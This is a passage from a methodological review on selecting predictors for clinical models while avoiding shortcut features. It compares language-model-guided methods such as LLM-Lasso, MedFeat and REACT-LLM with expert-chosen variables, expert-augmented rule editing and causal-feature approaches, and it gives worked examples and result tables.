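The actual penalties were also too similar to remove a strong predictor. In the cancer experiments, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the penalties to between 2.1 and 3. With η = 1, the maximum they allowed in two of the three experiments, the largest penalty weight is only 1.43 times the smallest. In the example above, that ratio would leave the token with a coefficient of about 0.31. With η = 4, the maximum in the third experiment, the ratio would be 4.2.

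### What LLM-Lasso improved

The main experiments classified cancers from gene activity. Two used unpublished lymphoma data with 1,592 genes and only 130 or 161 samples. The third used public lung cancer data with 1,000 genes and 1,017 samples. In one version, the language model could look up each gene in OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and the diseases linked to them. This version made fewer errors than the ordinary LASSO and the other methods while using fewer genes. To tell slow-growing from aggressive lymphoma, it favored genes such as BCL2 and BCL6, which earlier research had linked to the change from one to the other. The ordinary LASSO did not select these genes consistently.

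With ten times as many genes as patients, some genes will match the diagnosis by chance. A chance match in the training samples usually disappears in the validation samples, so cross-validation can show whether the language model's advice about that gene is good. A shortcut persists in both sets, so LLM-Lasso addresses a different problem from shortcut learning, although both involve misleading correlations. Like *LLM-Select*, it has no test of distribution shift. The researchers randomly split their data into equal training and test halves ten times.

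The model is prompted for predictors too. For the cancers, it is told to give low penalties to "highly predictive" genes, but only based on established evidence or a strong biological rationale. This restriction might exclude some shortcuts, such as a gene whose measurements depend on the laboratory. But the penalties may also contain biases from the medical literature. Zhang and colleagues point out that cross-validation can reduce such a bias only if the data don't contain it too.

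### Clinical features for other years and other patients

A language model can also design new variables from existing ones. *MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a classifier and computes SHAP values, which measure how much each variable contributes to the classifier's predictions. It then samples small sets of variables, favoring the more important ones, and prompts GPT-4o to combine them into a clinically meaningful feature. The program adds the best candidate if its validation score exceeds a threshold, then starts another round.

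In one run, GPT-4o proposed multiplying a patient's age by their neighbourhood's poverty score, because poverty might make old age more dangerous. This raised the validation AUROC for predicting death from 0.736 to 0.758.

The researchers tested the method on hospital patients in Oxford, intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, and participants in a US survey of people over 50. The table gives AUROC for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. "Tuned" means the researchers also searched for the classifier's best settings.

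| Task | Default settings, before / after | Tuned, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 24 hours, Oxford | 0.686 / 0.740 | 0.840 / 0.847 |
| Death within 10 years, US survey | 0.689 / 0.708 | 0.773 / 0.778 |
| Death within 24 hours, intensive care | 0.760 / 0.776 | 0.861 / 0.861 |
| Discharge the next day, Oxford | 0.709 / 0.711 | 0.725 / 0.726 |
| Heart failure within 30 days, MIMIC-IV | 0.685 / 0.687 | 0.716 / 0.720 |

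Tuning the classifier improved performance far more than adding the new features, which helped very little once it was tuned. With default settings, OpenFE, a program that combines variables without a language model, scored 0.765 on heart failure, well above MedFeat. The new features were somewhat more useful for logistic regression, which can't combine variables by itself. They raised its tuned AUROC for intensive care deaths from 0.761 to 0.781.

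Unlike the two earlier studies, the one by Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested the features under changed conditions. In one experiment, the researchers used features designed for intensive care patients in Boston to predict deaths among general inpatients in Oxford. Over five runs, the features raised AUROC and made it vary less. But the researchers retrained the classifier on Oxford patients, so it could relearn how each feature related to death there. The experiment therefore shows that the same combinations of variables are useful in both places, but not that a classifier trained in Boston would work in Oxford, which is a harder test for a shortcut to pass.

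The other experiment tested performance over time. The researchers trained a classifier with the new features on Oxford data from before 2020, then used it unchanged on data from 2020 to 2024. They compared it with a classifier without the new features, which they retrained every year on all earlier data. The retrained classifier did much worse in 2021 and only partly recovered, while the unchanged one was steadier and scored higher in most years.

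The two classifiers differ in both their features and their training data, so this result may not mean that the features are stable. The pandemic may have made the 2020 data unrepresentative of 2021, in which case retraining itself could have hurt performance. Comparing them with a third classifier, trained before 2020 without the new features, would separate the effect of the features from that of retraining. Default settings might also explain part of the gap, since tuning alone raised the AUROC on this task from 0.686 to 0.840.

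MedFeat's design does little to keep shortcuts out. If a classifier relies heavily on a hospital token, the token gets a high SHAP value, and the program includes it more often among the variables GPT-4o can use to build new features. Features that strengthen the token's signal then get better validation scores. GPT-4o could leave the token out, but it is instructed to improve the classifier's performance and prioritize important variables.

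### Asking for causes

In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal features help language models predict seven outcomes for intensive care patients, including death in hospital, sepsis, acute kidney injury and readmission within 30 days. They took 8,000 patients each from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases from the same Boston hospital, and described the patients with more than 260 variables.

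They obtained lists of causal features in three ways. Three algorithms inferred from patterns in the data which variables influence which outcomes, language models edited the algorithms' lists using medical knowledge, and language models wrote lists of their own. A language model then read a description of each patient containing only the listed features and estimated the probability of the outcome. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven outcomes for two of the models. Its edited lists are based on those from GES, one of the three algorithms.

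| Model and data | All variables | Edited list | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, MIMIC-III | 0.657 | 0.640 | 0.656 |
| Gemini Pro, MIMIC-IV | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-8B, MIMIC-III | 0.637 | 0.645 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-8B, MIMIC-IV | 0.639 | 0.654 | 0.648 |

The differences are small. The algorithms' unedited lists often made predictions worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms make strict assumptions that clinical data violate, such as that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. The models' own lists were more successful, leaving out many variables with almost no drop in AUROC.

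Some of the edits are similar to rejecting a chest drain as a predictor. OpenAI's o3-mini removed the antibiotic vancomycin from a list of causes of repeated intensive care stays, and acetaminophen from a list of causes of long hospital stays. Doctors give both drugs in response to illness, so their use may reflect the doctor's decisions more than the patient's condition.

The experiment provides little evidence about removing shortcuts, however, because the language models were not trained on the hospital's records and so could not have learned shortcuts from them. They also predicted deaths in MIMIC-III less well than XGBoost, with a best AUROC of 0.870 compared with 0.909. On readmission, most scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

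*REACT-LLM* also doesn't cleanly separate causes from predictors. Its prompt defines direct causal relationships as features that "directly cause or strongly predict the outcome", and a shortcut fits the second half of that definition. A better comparison would be to ask the same model for a list of predictors and a list of causes, train an ordinary classifier on each, and test both at another hospital. *REACT-LLM* has no such test, so it doesn't show whether causal choices transfer better to new settings.

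### Has the model already seen the answers?

A language model may choose good predictors because it draws on general knowledge of the subject, or because its training data included the dataset itself or papers reporting which variables worked best. General medical knowledge comes from many hospitals, so it is less likely to include shortcuts specific to one of them. A model that has memorized published results from a single hospital may choose that hospital's shortcuts as predictors.

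| Study | Data the model had probably not seen | What it may have read |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Select | Four datasets from 2023, and tables newly built from MIMIC-IV | Papers on the ten older datasets and on MIMIC-IV |
| LLM-Lasso | Unpublished lymphoma data, and Spotify data from 2024 | Research on the same genes and cancers |
| MedFeat | Oxford patient records | Papers on MIMIC-IV and on the US survey |
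| REACT-LLM | None chosen for this purpose | Papers on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV |

*LLM-Select* reports good results on new datasets, so memory of the exact data can't fully explain how well the models choose. Some of these tasks were easy, though. For the basketball players, the best data-driven methods had an average error of only about 0.06 points per game, so the other columns must have almost determined the answer, and anyone who knows how basketball is scored could pick out the useful ones.

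Using new tables from MIMIC-IV doesn't rule out that a model had read published findings about the same records. Access to the records requires special credentials, but researchers have published widely on them. The same concern applies to the US survey in *MedFeat*. GPT-4o could have read a 2020 study by Puterman and colleagues of how well 57 economic, behavioral, social and psychological factors predict death, which *MedFeat* followed in preparing its data.

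Two of the studies disguised the names. Jeong and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "feature_1", and GPT-4's choices became worse than random on 11 of the 14 small datasets. On reoffending, for example, the average AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.622, compared with 0.769 for random selection. Zhang and colleagues replaced 800 gene names with random strings. GPT-4o made up biological roles for the fake genes, and selecting by its scores alone did worse than random. LLM-Lasso still did about as well as the ordinary LASSO, because cross-validation could reduce the influence of the useless scores.

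These tests show that the models rely on the names, but not why the names help, because a meaningless label hides both a variable's meaning and any clue to which dataset it comes from. Rewording the names would separate these two explanations better. If researchers changed "number of times pregnant" to "previous pregnancies", reworded the other names and reordered the columns, the dataset would be harder to recognise, but a model could still use its medical knowledge. A large drop in performance would suggest memorisation. Wang and colleagues report that language models can infer causal relations among variables with coded names, but medical codes don't hide meaning well because they are standard and public, so a model can have learned what they mean.

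Meaningless labels would be more informative for MedFeat. GPT-4o would still see which variables matter most to the classifier and could multiply or average them without knowing what they were. If the resulting features worked as well as those made with the real names, the gains would come from this search and not from clinical knowledge. In *REACT-LLM*, the language model needs the names both to choose the features and to predict the outcome. Researchers would have to disguise the names while the model chose features and restore them for prediction. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the model had chosen badly or had failed to understand the description of the patient.

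## What happens in clinical research when experts choose the predictors?

Medical researchers chose predictors by their meaning long before language models existed, and several studies have compared experts' choices with what an algorithm picks from the data. The idea that experts should choose the variables but not make the final prediction comes from older work in psychology. Dawes reviewed this work in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and concluded that people are good at picking relevant variables and knowing whether higher values of each one predict a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining the variables into a single prediction.

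Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Even a very crude formula can beat an expert's overall impression. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students. A regression on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Simply adding up the three variables with equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the exact gap is uncertain. The equal-weight formula is:

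$$\hat{y} = \sum_j s_j z_j$$

Here zⱼ is variable j, rescaled so that all the variables have the same average and spread, and sⱼ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the expert expects the outcome to rise or fall with that variable. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. The formula never uses the training labels, so it can include a shortcut only if the expert chooses one as a predictor.

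### Why choose before looking at the outcomes?

*Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (Dyer, 2025) reviews methodologists' advice to medical researchers. For a prediction model, the advice is to start by listing the known predictors, using earlier studies and expert advice. Researchers can then use an algorithm to shorten the list if it is too long or if they are unsure about some variables.

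Choosing variables by their relation to the outcome in one sample exaggerates that relation. Suppose a predictor's true coefficient is 0.1, and its estimate varies between samples with a standard error of 0.1. A researcher who keeps only statistically significant predictors will keep this one only if its estimate is about 0.2 or more. This happens in about 17% of samples, and the average estimate in those samples is 0.25, two and a half times the true value. If the researcher also tests 500 variables unrelated to the outcome, about 25 will be significant at the 5% level by chance.

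Judgment and data can work together, as they did in QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. For the second version, the developers included variables that earlier research had linked to these diseases, and used no algorithm to shorten the list. For the third, they proposed more variables based on new research or guidelines, then tested them on data from 7.9 million people. They kept a yes-or-no variable only if it was statistically significant and changed the risk by more than about 10%.

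These precautions mainly guard against chance correlations, so they don't reliably exclude a shortcut such as the hospital's metal token. Choosing predictors beforehand keeps the token out only if the experts leave it off their list.

Experts may also choose too many predictors. In *Application of a practice-based approach in variable selection*, Snigurska, Ser and colleagues (2023) collected 504 candidate predictors of delirium in hospital patients from 34 earlier studies. Nine clinicians, six of them nurses, judged each candidate. At least two clinicians endorsed 484 (96%), and all nine agreed on 47.

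The researchers had to remove three of those 47 (physical restraints, sedation status and withdrawal) because they were part of the study's own definition of delirium. A model that used them would be predicting delirium from parts of its definition. The researchers kept length of hospital stay, which all nine clinicians had also endorsed. Nobody knows the full length of a stay until the patient leaves, and delirium can prolong it.

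The clinicians were asked, "Do you consider this to be associated with delirium?" Restraints are associated with delirium, so they were right to say yes, but the question did not ask whether restraints were a shortcut. Researchers run into the same problem when they ask language models which variables predict an outcome.

### Experts against hundreds of variables

Steele, Denaxas and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models*, compared experts' choices of predictors with data-driven ones for predicting death from any cause, using the records of 82,197 English patients with coronary artery disease. Experts had chosen 27 predictors, including age, smoking, diabetes, heart failure and several blood tests. The larger dataset had 586 variables covering diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and measurements.

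The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen patients will die first:

$$C = P(r_i > r_j \mid T_i < T_j)$$

Here r is a patient's predicted risk and T is the time until that patient's death. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three patients die after one, three and six years, and a model predicts risks of 70%, 20% and 40% for them. It puts two of the three pairs in the right order, so its C-index is 0.67.

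| Model | Variables used | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cox regression, chosen by experts | 27 | 0.793 |
| Random forest, chosen from the data | 98 | 0.797 |
| Elastic net, chosen from the data | 270 | 0.801 |

Cox regression is the traditional model for survival times, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The elastic net, which is closely related to the LASSO, correctly ordered about 8 more pairs in every 1,000 than the experts' model. Age alone correctly ordered 740 in every 1,000.

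Several automatic selections did worse than the experts' list. A random forest that used all 586 variables performed badly. Ranking the variables by their importance to that forest didn't help much, because the ranking changed considerably each time the researchers ran the algorithm. Keeping the variables with the fewest missing values worked better, but still not as well as the experts' list. The random forest beat the experts only when the researchers ranked the variables by how much patients' survival differed across each variable's values.

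Whether a test result was missing helped predict death. Doctors monitor creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in people who take certain drugs, and are less likely to measure it in healthy people. Patients without a creatinine result therefore had a lower risk of death. By contrast, doctors measure cholesterol as part of preventive care, and patients without a cholesterol result had a higher risk. The experts' best model filled in missing values with estimates, so it could not use this information directly.

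A gap in the records predicts death because of how doctors work, so it can be a shortcut like the metal token. If a clinic began to measure creatinine in everyone, the gap would disappear along with its predictive value. Home visits and laxative prescriptions also ranked high in the data-driven models. Both are signs of frailty that experts would probably not have listed for a heart disease model, but they have a similar weakness. Steele and colleagues warn that the predictive value of home visits depends on who qualifies for them and how doctors record them, which can vary between health systems and over time.

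Two smaller studies also found that experts could do nearly as well with far fewer variables. Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, predicted deaths among 7,777 patients with severe asthma in MIMIC-III, the older of the two Boston intensive care databases. Their program first found 753 patterns in which a laboratory result came before and after a particular drug or procedure. Three of the researchers reviewed these patterns and kept 82 that made clinical sense for asthma. The 82 patterns involved only 11 laboratory tests. The table gives the AUROC of models that used only laboratory results:

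| Laboratory tests used | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, ranked by the data | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 16, ranked by the data | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 42, ranked by the data | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 11, chosen by clinicians | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Predictions from the clinicians' 11 tests scored within 0.01 of predictions from all 42, and higher than those from the 16 tests that ranked highest in the data. Adding age, sex and ethnicity made more difference than the choice of tests, raising the logistic regression's score to 0.73 with 42 tests and 0.72 with 11.

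De Laet, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2017), in *Does expert knowledge improve automatic probabilistic classification of gait joint motion patterns*, studied how children with cerebral palsy walk. They had 1,719 recordings of 356 children, with 1,010 features for each recording, and classified the movement of eleven joints or joint phases into patterns that experts had defined. The table shows the average accuracy of two simple classifiers:

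| Features used | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by experts, about 2 for each movement | 91% | 91% |
| All 1,010 | 76% | 87% |
| Chosen by an algorithm, about 9 for each movement | 93% | 93% |

The experts had an advantage here because the features they chose were part of what the labels meant. The panel that defined the movement patterns had also listed the features that characterise them, and clinical experts then used those definitions to label the recordings. Even so, the panel had not written down everything. For one hip movement, classifiers using its features and cut-offs reached only 84% to 85%, while two expert raters had agreed with each other 94% of the time. De Laet and colleagues suggest checking whether the definitions capture how experts decide.

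### Why a test on the same hospital's patients can mislead

All three comparisons tested the models on patients from the same source as the training data. Steele and colleagues held back a random third of their cohort, Roe and colleagues used a single hospital's database, and De Laet and colleagues used recordings from one laboratory. Dyer calls this internal validation. External validation uses data from a new source, such as another hospital.

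A shortcut still improves accuracy in an internal test, as it would have in *LLM-Select*. Leaving out home visits because they depend on local rules therefore lowers accuracy in that test. When the experts' predictors do slightly worse in an internal test, the experts may have overlooked something useful or correctly excluded a shortcut.

The internal results give a rough estimate of how much performance models lose when experts choose the predictors. In these studies, using the experts' list instead of the best data-driven alternative lowered C-index by 0.008, AUROC by up to 0.01 when the models used only laboratory results, and accuracy by two percentage points. That is a small loss if the list also removes a serious shortcut, but only an external test, or knowledge of how doctors produced the data, can show whether it does.

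### The asthma patients who seemed safe

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case of misleading data that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model for deciding how urgently pneumonia patients needed care had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was highly effective.

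Suppose that 15% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. If the asthma patients all receive intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for them and 10% for the others. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs intensive care would send asthma patients to an ordinary ward because they seem to be at lower risk, and 15% of them would die.

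Asthma is a shortcut feature here because it predicts survival only as long as doctors don't follow the model. Testing the model at another hospital might well not reveal the problem, since doctors there probably send asthma patients to intensive care too. Balanced data would be hard to obtain ethically, because someone would have to withhold intensive care from patients who need it. A doctor who reads the model can notice the mistake without any new data. In this case, people found it because one of the models consisted of readable rules.

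Deleting asthma from the model would not fully solve the problem, because the model in the example would then give asthma patients roughly the average risk, which is still well below 15%. The repair also needs someone who knows that asthma raises the risk. Dawes credits experts with this kind of knowledge about the direction of an effect. KnoBo, the concept-based image classifier, gets this kind of knowledge from a language model and uses it to penalise weights with the wrong sign.

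### Penalising rules that clinicians find implausible

Expert-augmented machine learning, which Gennatas and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns this kind of inspection into a procedure. Digitale and colleagues used it to predict when doctors could successfully remove the breathing tube from a child in intensive care. The method has five steps:

1. A program trains many small decision trees and turns them into rules. Each rule defines a subgroup, such as "under 10 years old and breathing fewer than 30 times a minute".
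2. A LASSO regression selects the most useful rules. In this study, it kept 46 of 96.
3. Clinicians compare each subgroup with all the patients and rate its chance of success on a five-point scale, from much higher to much lower. They see the subgroup's typical values but not its actual results.
4. The program ranks the subgroups twice, once by their success rate in the training data and once by the clinicians' average rating.
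5. It then fits the model again, and either penalises rules according to the disagreement between the two rankings or drops the rules with the largest disagreements.

The measure of disagreement takes into account how much the clinicians agreed with one another:

$$d = \frac{\text{rank in the data} - \text{rank by clinicians}}{\text{standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings}}$$

Rank 1 means the lowest chance of success and rank 46 the highest. One subgroup consisted of children with low airway pressure who were barely responsive. It ranked 30th in the data but 4th among the clinicians, who thought its chances were poor. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.69, so d is 26/0.69, or about 38. The table compares this subgroup with three others:

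| Subgroup | Rank in the data | Rank by clinicians | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator for 12 hours, lightly sedated | 1 | 43 | 0.65 | −65 |
| Low airway pressure, barely responsive | 30 | 4 | 0.69 | 38 |
| No surgery that day, low ventilator rate | 17 | 32 | 0.41 | −37 |
| Low ventilator pressure, no leg movement | 11 | 33 | 1.06 | −21 |

The last subgroup has a larger difference in rank than the one above it (22 places against 15) but a much smaller d, because the clinicians disagreed among themselves about it.

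The researchers trained the model on patients from one children's intensive care unit. They tested it on later patients from that unit and on patients from a second unit in the same medical system. The table gives AUROC for the original model and three of the seven versions that used the clinicians' ratings:

| Model | Same unit, later patients | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Without clinicians' ratings | 0.817 | 0.791 |
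| All rules kept, disagreements penalised | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

All seven versions did slightly worse than the original model at the first unit and slightly better at the second. This would be expected if the clinicians had removed patterns peculiar to the first unit. Testing only at that unit would have made their changes look like a mistake. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gennatas and colleagues found something similar in 2020. The experts' input did not improve predictions on the test set, but it did on another sample. It also exposed a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both a predictor and the outcome.

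The improvement at the second unit was small. It was statistically significant for only three of the seven versions, and Digitale and colleagues consider it unlikely to matter clinically. They had no third dataset for choosing how many rules to drop, so they could only report every version. None of the versions dropped three rules at random before refitting the model, so some of the gain might come from using a simpler model or a different kind of regression rather than from the clinicians' judgment.

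It is also unclear whether the clinicians were wrong about the subgroup where they disagreed most with the training data. No child in the first subgroup of the table had the tube successfully removed 12 hours later in the training data, but the clinicians rated the subgroup's chances among the best. The subgroup did better in both test sets, so the zero rate was partly specific to the training patients. But Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the question as being about children whose doctors were ready to remove the tube after only 12 hours, who probably have healthy lungs. The rule required only that 12 hours had passed, and most children were not ready by then.

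### Experts are better at editing rules than at writing them

The 25 clinicians in the breathing-tube study each needed about 20 minutes, or less than 30 seconds per rule. They could work this quickly because the program had already written the rules, which seems to be the harder part. Trojan and colleagues instead had a cancer expert write rules for predicting when patients would need an unplanned visit to a doctor or hospital, based on symptoms that 214 patients had recorded in a phone app. One rule was the combination of fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough. The researchers set the exact thresholds using a standard scale of symptom severity.

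The expert's seven rules caught none of the 54 unplanned visits. They used sensible symptoms, but it was hard to choose combinations and thresholds that fit real patients, and Dawes would have predicted that people do this badly. Rules learned from the data also performed poorly, with a recall of 19% and a precision of 5%. But two cancer specialists could understand the learned rules and suggest improvements, such as adding a condition or replacing a visit to the doctor with a blood test.

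*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave experts much more power to edit the model. The system warns of dangerous drops in intensive care patients' blood pressure or oxygen, using heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level recorded every second. The researchers trained a random forest on patients in Guangzhou, turned it into 3,198 rules, and used a LASSO to cut these to 389. After three experts scored the rules for plausibility, 180 remained. A panel of 15 experts then changed or added conditions, and a program searched for the best new thresholds.

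The table gives F1 scores. The Boston patients come from MIMIC-III, so they are a much harder external test than patients from a second unit in the same medical system.

| Model | Guangzhou | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Before the LASSO and the experts | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| After the LASSO, 389 rules | 0.52 | not reported |
| After the experts, 180 rules | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The first row uses the random forest's standard cut-off in Boston. With a cut-off tuned for the F1 score, the forest reached 0.48 there. The final system kept its lead on another continent, but it isn't clear how much of this lead came from the experts, because the LASSO and the new thresholds also contributed. The main comparison in Boston leaves out the version with 389 rules, which would have separated the experts' contribution from the LASSO's.

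In the breathing-tube study, the experts' input helped only at the second unit, as one would expect if it removed a shortcut. In the vital-signs study, by contrast, the final system's lead was about as large in Guangzhou as in Boston, which looks more like a general improvement than a correction of something specific to Guangzhou.

How Wang and colleagues filtered the rules may explain part of this difference. They deleted a rule for implausibility only if it had the lowest possible expert score and was among the least accurate third in the training data. A strong shortcut is accurate in the training data, so it would survive this filter even if every expert considered it nonsense, though the 15 experts might still have changed the rule later. The original form of expert-augmented machine learning, by contrast, penalises an implausible rule however well it fits the data.

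The F1 score doesn't show that the experts' system caught fewer emergencies and gave less warning than the random forest with the tuned cut-off. The experts' system caught 1,045 of the 2,529 emergencies in Boston, typically 20 minutes in advance. The random forest caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes in advance, but with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' rules were conservative.

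### From clinicians to language models

None of these studies used a language model as the expert, but the division of work that Dawes recommends should also work with one. A language model can name the relevant variables and their directions, and a regression can set the weights. In *REACT-LLM*, a trained classifier also predicted deaths better than the language models did. Reviewing 46 short rules would take a language model a few minutes, so researchers could repeat the review for every new version of a classifier.

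The formula for disagreement would need to change if a language model replaced the clinicians, because it divides by the spread of the ratings. The spread is a sensible measure of confidence when 25 clinicians with different training answer separately, but 25 answers from one language model may be almost identical because they come from the same model. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of 5 ranks gives a d of 100, higher than any rule received from the clinicians. Using several different models would help somewhat, though they were probably trained on many of the same texts.

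Clinicians also showed when they didn't know something. In the delirium study, at least one of the nine clinicians left the answer blank for 365 of the 504 candidate predictors, and Snigurska and colleagues counted each blank as a "no". Language models are more inclined to answer every question, as GPT-4o did with the fake gene names. A prompt would at least have to offer "don't know" as an answer, and researchers would have to check that the model chose it when appropriate.

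Some of the clinicians' most useful knowledge was about how their colleagues work. The asthma error is obvious to someone who knows that these patients go straight to intensive care. A language model could probably also explain the error, but the case is so well known that a correct answer might come from having read about it. A better test would use an unpublished local practice, such as one hospital's rule about who gets a home visit, which a nurse there would know but the model could not know unless someone told it.

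Local knowledge can also be a disadvantage. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that the breathing-tube model mostly predicted when clinicians would choose to remove the tube, because the data rarely show what would have happened if they had tried earlier. The clinicians who rated the rules worked in the same two units. If they tend to wait too long with certain children, both the data and their ratings will indicate that those children are not ready, and d will be close to zero. A language model has learned from texts about many hospitals, so it is less likely to reflect the habits of one unit, but it may well reflect habits common throughout medicine.

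## Does keeping only causal features help when conditions change?

Instead of rating features one by one, a judge could also follow the general principle of keeping only those that influence the outcome. Statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, this gives the best protection against changes in the data. But on real datasets, it has mostly made predictions worse.

### Why causes should be the safest choice

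Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realised in 1943 that an outcome keeps the same relation to its direct causes when other parts of a system change. Suppose someone fits a predictor at one hospital and uses it at others. The hospitals may differ in their patients' features in any way, but the differences must not act directly on the outcome or alter the mechanism by which the features produce it. If the data also include every direct cause, the causal coefficients solve this problem:

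$$\min_b \; \max_{e} \; \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\right]$$

Here Yᵉ and Xᵉ are the outcome and the features at hospital e, and b contains the coefficients of a linear predictor. The solution is the b that minimizes the error at the worst possible hospital. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Meinshausen showed that the causal predictor is the only solution if changes of any strength can affect every variable except the outcome. A non-causal feature could then change so much that a predictor relying on it would become arbitrarily bad.

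A simplified model of skin cancer shows both the benefit and its price. It comes from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*. The outcome Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3 + t, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

Each U is independent noise with variance 1. The shift t is zero in the training population. In the new population, the first symptom shifts by t, perhaps because it looks different on another skin tone. The causes may shift too, but this adds no error because Y shifts with them. A regression on all four features predicts (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, so the symptom's shift moves the prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the expected squared error.

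| Features used | Expected squared error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the steady symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

If either symptom could shift by any amount, the only way to guarantee a limited error would be to use the causes alone. But using all four features is more accurate until the first symptom shifts by about 2.4 times the standard deviation of its noise. So whether keeping only causal features helps in practice depends on how large real shifts are.

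### Sixteen tests on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the principle on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. About half the tasks concerned health, and the others covered topics such as income, unemployment, education and voting. Each dataset contained natural groups, called domains, so the researchers could train classifiers on some domains and test them on others.

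They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set, "arguably causal", also included features that may influence the outcome, even if the outcome influences them in return. For anti-causal features, they applied the first test in reverse. For the diabetes task, in which the domains were defined by race, the sorting was as follows:

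| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance is anti-causal because having diabetes gives people a reason to buy insurance to cover the cost of treatment.

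Using all the features gave the best accuracy on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new domains. The arguably causal set came second, and the strictly causal set last. On seven tasks, classifiers with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common class. Accuracy also dropped significantly less between the old and new domains with all features than with only causal features on seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the classifier always predicted the more common class.

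On the five tasks that had anti-causal features, those features alone were no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domains on all five tasks. A judge that kept only causes would discard high blood pressure and heart disease when predicting diabetes, much as it would discard the words about a nurse's work in the biographies.

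Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exception to the overall pattern was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain improved when they removed the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, such as rounding, even though the skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly.

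Algorithms that infer causes from data rarely found any, and one listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses cause and effect. Training methods designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

The comparison partly tests how much information the classifier has. For deaths in hospital, the researchers had 7,491 features and classed five as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. A classifier using only the five might perform worse than one using all 7,491, even if the five were much more stable. Comparing the five with five non-causal features of similar predictive strength would separate the effect of using causal features from the effect of having less information. But anyone who keeps only causal features in a real classifier also loses that information, so the result still matters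 in practice.

### Causes can be unstable, and other features can be stable

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that these tests did not meet the theory's conditions. For three tasks where causal features had done especially badly, they used Nastl and Hardt's measurements to examine how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. On the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relations to income changed a lot. So did the relation of age to public health coverage. For many features outside the causal sets, the relation to the label hardly changed.

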